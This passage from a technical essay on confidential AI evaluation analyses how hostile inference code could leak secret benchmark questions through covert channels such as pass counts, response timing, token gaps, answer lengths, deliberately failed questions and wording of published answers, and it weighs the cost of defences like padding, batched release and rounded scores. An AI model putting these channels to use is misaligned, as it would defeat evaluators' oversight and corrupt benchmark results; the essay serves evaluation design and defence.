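| One pass count | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Ten subscores of 100 questions each | $101^{10}$ | 67 bits |
| Pass or fail for every question | $2^{1000}$ | 1,000 bits |
| One of 1,000 response times for every answer | $1000^{1000}$ | 9,966 bits |

English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before. Inference code can exploit this by using its language model to compress text, which the owner can then decompress with the same model. The pass count could therefore leak about ten characters, and the response times about 33 whole questions. Questions full of numbers or program code compress less well, so fewer of them would fit.

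The host can realistically distinguish a thousand response times if the code can delay an answer by up to ten seconds and the host measures hundredths of a second. With a clock accurate to a microsecond, the host could distinguish ten million response times per answer, but the limit would rise only to about 23,000 bits. If the host could only tell fast answers from slow ones, the test could still leak 1,000 bits, the equivalent of three questions. The evaluator reduces the leak more by giving the host fewer events to observe than by making the timing of each one less precise.

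Ten bits can identify which of 1,000 known benchmarks the evaluator is using, though they can't hold a new question. The owner could number the benchmarks in advance and write code that recognises number 417 and gets exactly 417 answers right. That would usually ruin the model's score. A more careful owner might shift the score by at most 15 passes, which gives 16 possible values, or four bits. That is enough to reveal which of 16 subjects the test covers, and the evaluator would hardly notice the shift. The code would need to identify which of its answers were right, but a good model can often do this on easy questions.

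The format of a score also affects how much it can leak. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that runs a benchmark and publishes a single combined result. The paper's experiments used 500 prompts per benchmark, so a pass count would reveal at most nine bits. One test instead averages how closely the model's summaries match reference summaries, and the model scored about 0.47. If the enclave printed this average to 15 decimal places, hostile code might hide nearly 50 bits in the digits. Rounding to two decimal places would reduce that to fewer than seven bits.

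Errors also count as outcomes. If the owner learns on which question the server crashed, that adds 1,000 possible outcomes to the 1,001 pass counts, and about one bit to what can leak.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about honest models

Even honest models leak information through the size and timing of encrypted messages. Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model produces it. Ordinary internet encryption hides the text but adds only a constant to its length, so an eavesdropper can estimate each token's length.

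Streaming also exposes many separate times. As *Mirage* (2026) explains, a client waits for the first token and then for each later one. If the first token takes $t_1$ and the gap before token $i$ is $g_i$, an answer of $n$ tokens takes

$$t_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} g_i.$$

Anyone watching the stream can measure every gap between tokens. If hostile code made each gap either short or long, a 500-token answer could carry about 500 bits. A thousand such answers could carry 500,000 bits, more than enough for all 300,000 characters of the test.

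In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) measured how much an eavesdropper could learn without help from the code. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted replies and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions. They then tested the classifiers on 20 versions left out of the training data.

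For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of target questions it finds. Random guessing would score about 50%. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without a false alarm on 17 of the 28 models. They acknowledge that they projected this from a test in which target questions were much more common.

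They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text of varying length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake messages at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake messages typically doubled or tripled traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that experiment. But several services that already grouped tokens remained vulnerable, and *NetEcho* (2025) points out that packet size still helps an eavesdropper estimate the lengths of the tokens inside.

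OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. According to *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post about the research, OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each message, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too small to matter in practice. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. Some other providers declined to change anything or never replied to McDonald and Bar Or.

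Traffic can also reveal the type of question. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and the type of question, such as mathematics or program code, with 76.7%, compared with 17% for guessing. They used only 60 different questions, so the classifier might do worse on new ones.

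A host could probably tell which parts of a test involve programming, even if the owner's code is honest. Hostile code could reveal much more by encoding the questions in its delays and message lengths. Random padding is a weak defence against such code, which can repeat a signal until the randomness averages out.

### The price of hiding lengths and times

How much can leak through the answers depends first on who can read them. An answer of 500 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 8,300 bits. If the owner could read even 40 such answers, those answers could carry the whole test. In the Gemini pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, but this arrangement also means the owner can't check the evaluator's grading.

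Suppose the evaluator in the example also keeps the answers to itself, but the host can distinguish 1,000 lengths and 1,000 response times for each one. The owner also sees ten subscores. The numbers of outcomes multiply, so the bits add up to about 20,000, or 67 questions. The evaluator can reduce this step by step:

| Change, added to those above it | Most that can leak in one run | Price |
|---|---|---|
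| None | 19,998 bits | None |
| Pad all answers to the same length | 10,032 bits | More data to send |
| Send all answers together when the last is ready | 87 bits | No follow-up questions based on earlier answers |
| Send them at a time set in advance | 67 bits | Idle machines |
| Show the owner one pass count, not ten subscores | 10 bits | Less detail for the owner |
| Round the pass rate to the nearest 5% | 4.4 bits | Less precision for the owner |
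| Show the owner no score | 0 bits | The owner has to wait for publication |

A trusted program must do the padding, as Ryoan does with its fixed output size, because the secret code could pad each answer differently. The maximum length must be large enough that the program doesn't cut off long answers, which would lower the model's score.

Sending the answers together helps most, because the host then sees only the total time instead of a thousand separate times. If each answer has 1,000 possible durations, the total has 999,001 possible values and can leak about 20 bits. Setting the release time in advance removes those 20 bits. If the test usually takes 40 minutes and the evaluator allows two hours, the machines may sit idle for 80 minutes. Time protection in seL4 relies on the same kind of waiting. A trusted program also has to replace missing answers with encrypted filler, so that the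 host can't tell whether the server finished in time.

Releasing each answer at one of eight fixed times adds less delay, but the code could still send three bits per answer through its choice of time, or 3,000 bits over 1,000 answers.

Random delays are less efficient. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) measured how much delay a server needs to hide whether another customer's prompt was already in its cache from an attacker who times several requests. To reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1, where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty, the server had to add random delays averaging between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the timing difference it was trying to hide. Against an attacker that compared the earliest responses instead of averaging them, the delays had to reach 38 times that difference. In an evaluation, hostile code could also make the difference larger.

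### Rounded and noisy scores

Rounding loses the owner little useful information, because a score from 1,000 questions isn't very precise. If a model passes 80% of the questions, chance in the choice of questions gives the result a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes the score by at most another 2.5 points. It leaves only 21 possible scores, from 0 to 100%, so a rounded score can carry at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. The evaluator can keep the exact score for its own use.

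The evaluator could add random noise instead. Suppose a trusted program adds a whole number between −50 and 50 to the pass count, choosing all 101 values with equal probability. The noisy count has 1,101 possible values. Information theory measures what gets through as the uncertainty in the result minus the uncertainty due to noise, so one noisy count reveals at most

$$\log_2 1101-\log_2 101\approx 3.4\ \text{bits}.$$

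Rounding the count into ten bands of about 100 can leak up to 3.3 bits, with a similar maximum error, and is easier to explain. Noise also averages out, so the average of 100 noisy results for the same pass count will typically be within about three passes of the truth. The trusted program can prevent this by returning the same noisy result whenever the owner resubmits the same model and code.

Noise can also delay honest users. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database in which a change goes through only if every participant agrees. A participant with access to secrets can signal a bit by agreeing or refusing. The database can disguise the signal by making participants refuse at random. If 15 participants each refuse 10% of the time, the signal falls from one bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt, but an honest change takes about five attempts. If they each refuse 30%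 of the time, an honest change takes more than 200 attempts.

### Repeated runs

Over $r$ runs with the same questions, the limit is

$$r\log_2 N.$$

Exact pass counts from 30 runs could reveal about 300 bits, or one whole question. With scores rounded to the nearest 5%, this would take 69 runs. Rerunning the same code without randomness would send the same bits each time, but the owner could submit a new version for each run and have it send the next part of the question. A developer that tests a new version of its model every week has an ordinary reason to submit new versions.

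A cap on runs limits the total leak, and the evaluator should count failed runs too. Otherwise the owner could crash the server repeatedly and learn a little from each crash. But an honest owner with a faulty server may then use up its runs before getting a valid score. The owner can reduce this risk by first testing the server on public practice questions, which reveals nothing about the secret ones. The evaluator can also write new questions for later runs, but good questions are expensive.

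None of these limits holds if the owner can query the server after the test, so the evaluator has to destroy the enclave and its memory before the owner can do so. Schnabl and colleagues go further and start a fresh enclave with empty memory for each user's session, partly to prevent covert channels. Destroying the enclave means loading the model again for the next run. It also removes evidence that might explain a strange result, so the evaluator has to save the answers first.

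### Why a speed limit is the wrong standard

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers, set a standard for covert channels. It considered a channel's bandwidth high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, about the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Channels below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings, but a system should be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. The Orange Book accepted slow channels because closing them could slow the whole computer.

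These speeds are too high when the secret is a small set of valuable questions. At one bit per second, hostile code could send a 300-character question in five minutes and the whole test in three and a half days. Even at one bit every ten seconds, sending a question would take only 50 minutes. If the example test lasts an hour, its 1,000 response times can leak 33 questions at 2.8 bits per second, a rate far below what the Orange Book called high.

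Moskowitz and Kang give a more extreme example. Imagine a channel that takes one second to send the first bit, two seconds for the next, then four, and so on. The average speed over $n$ bits is

$$\frac{n}{2^n-1}$$

bits per second, which approaches zero as the message gets longer. In information theory the channel therefore has a capacity of zero. Yet it delivers the first four bits perfectly in 15 seconds, and a spy with a four-bit message needs no more than that.

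The "small message criterion", proposed for use alongside capacity, specifies how long a message the system's users can tolerate leaking, how quickly and how accurately. For test questions, speed hardly matters, because a model owner can wait months for a question to leak and still train on it. An evaluator would do better to limit the total number of bits that can leak over the life of the question set. A limit of 100 bits would allow ten runs with exact pass counts, or 22 with scores rounded to the nearest 5%, provided that all the answers are released together at a preset time.

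### Publishing questions that the model failed

Evaluators often publish some of the questions a model failed, because readers want to see the mistakes and the model's owner needs examples to correct them. Twenty questions of 300 characters contain about 6,000 bits, roughly 600 times as much as a pass count. Worrying about covert channels may seem pointless for an evaluator who publishes this much.

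This is a good argument against spending much money to prevent the last few bits of leakage. An evaluator that plans to publish 20 questions has little reason to leave expensive GPUs idle for 80 minutes to prevent a 20-bit leak. It still has good reason to send the answers together, because separate response times could leak more information than the published questions contain.

The evaluator also knows which questions it has published, so it can retire them and use the rest in later tests. After a covert leak, it would keep using the stolen questions and might mistake memorised answers for real ability.

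Publication gives hostile code another way to leak questions. The code can deliberately fail the questions the owner most wants to see, and it can hide other questions in the wording of its answers. At two bits per token, 20 published answers of 500 tokens each could carry 20,000 bits, or another 67 questions.

To prevent this, the evaluator can decide before the test which questions it is willing to publish and take its examples only from those. It can describe the model's mistakes in its own words instead of printing the answers. If the owner urgently needs to see a dangerous failure, the evaluator can write a new question that causes the same mistake.
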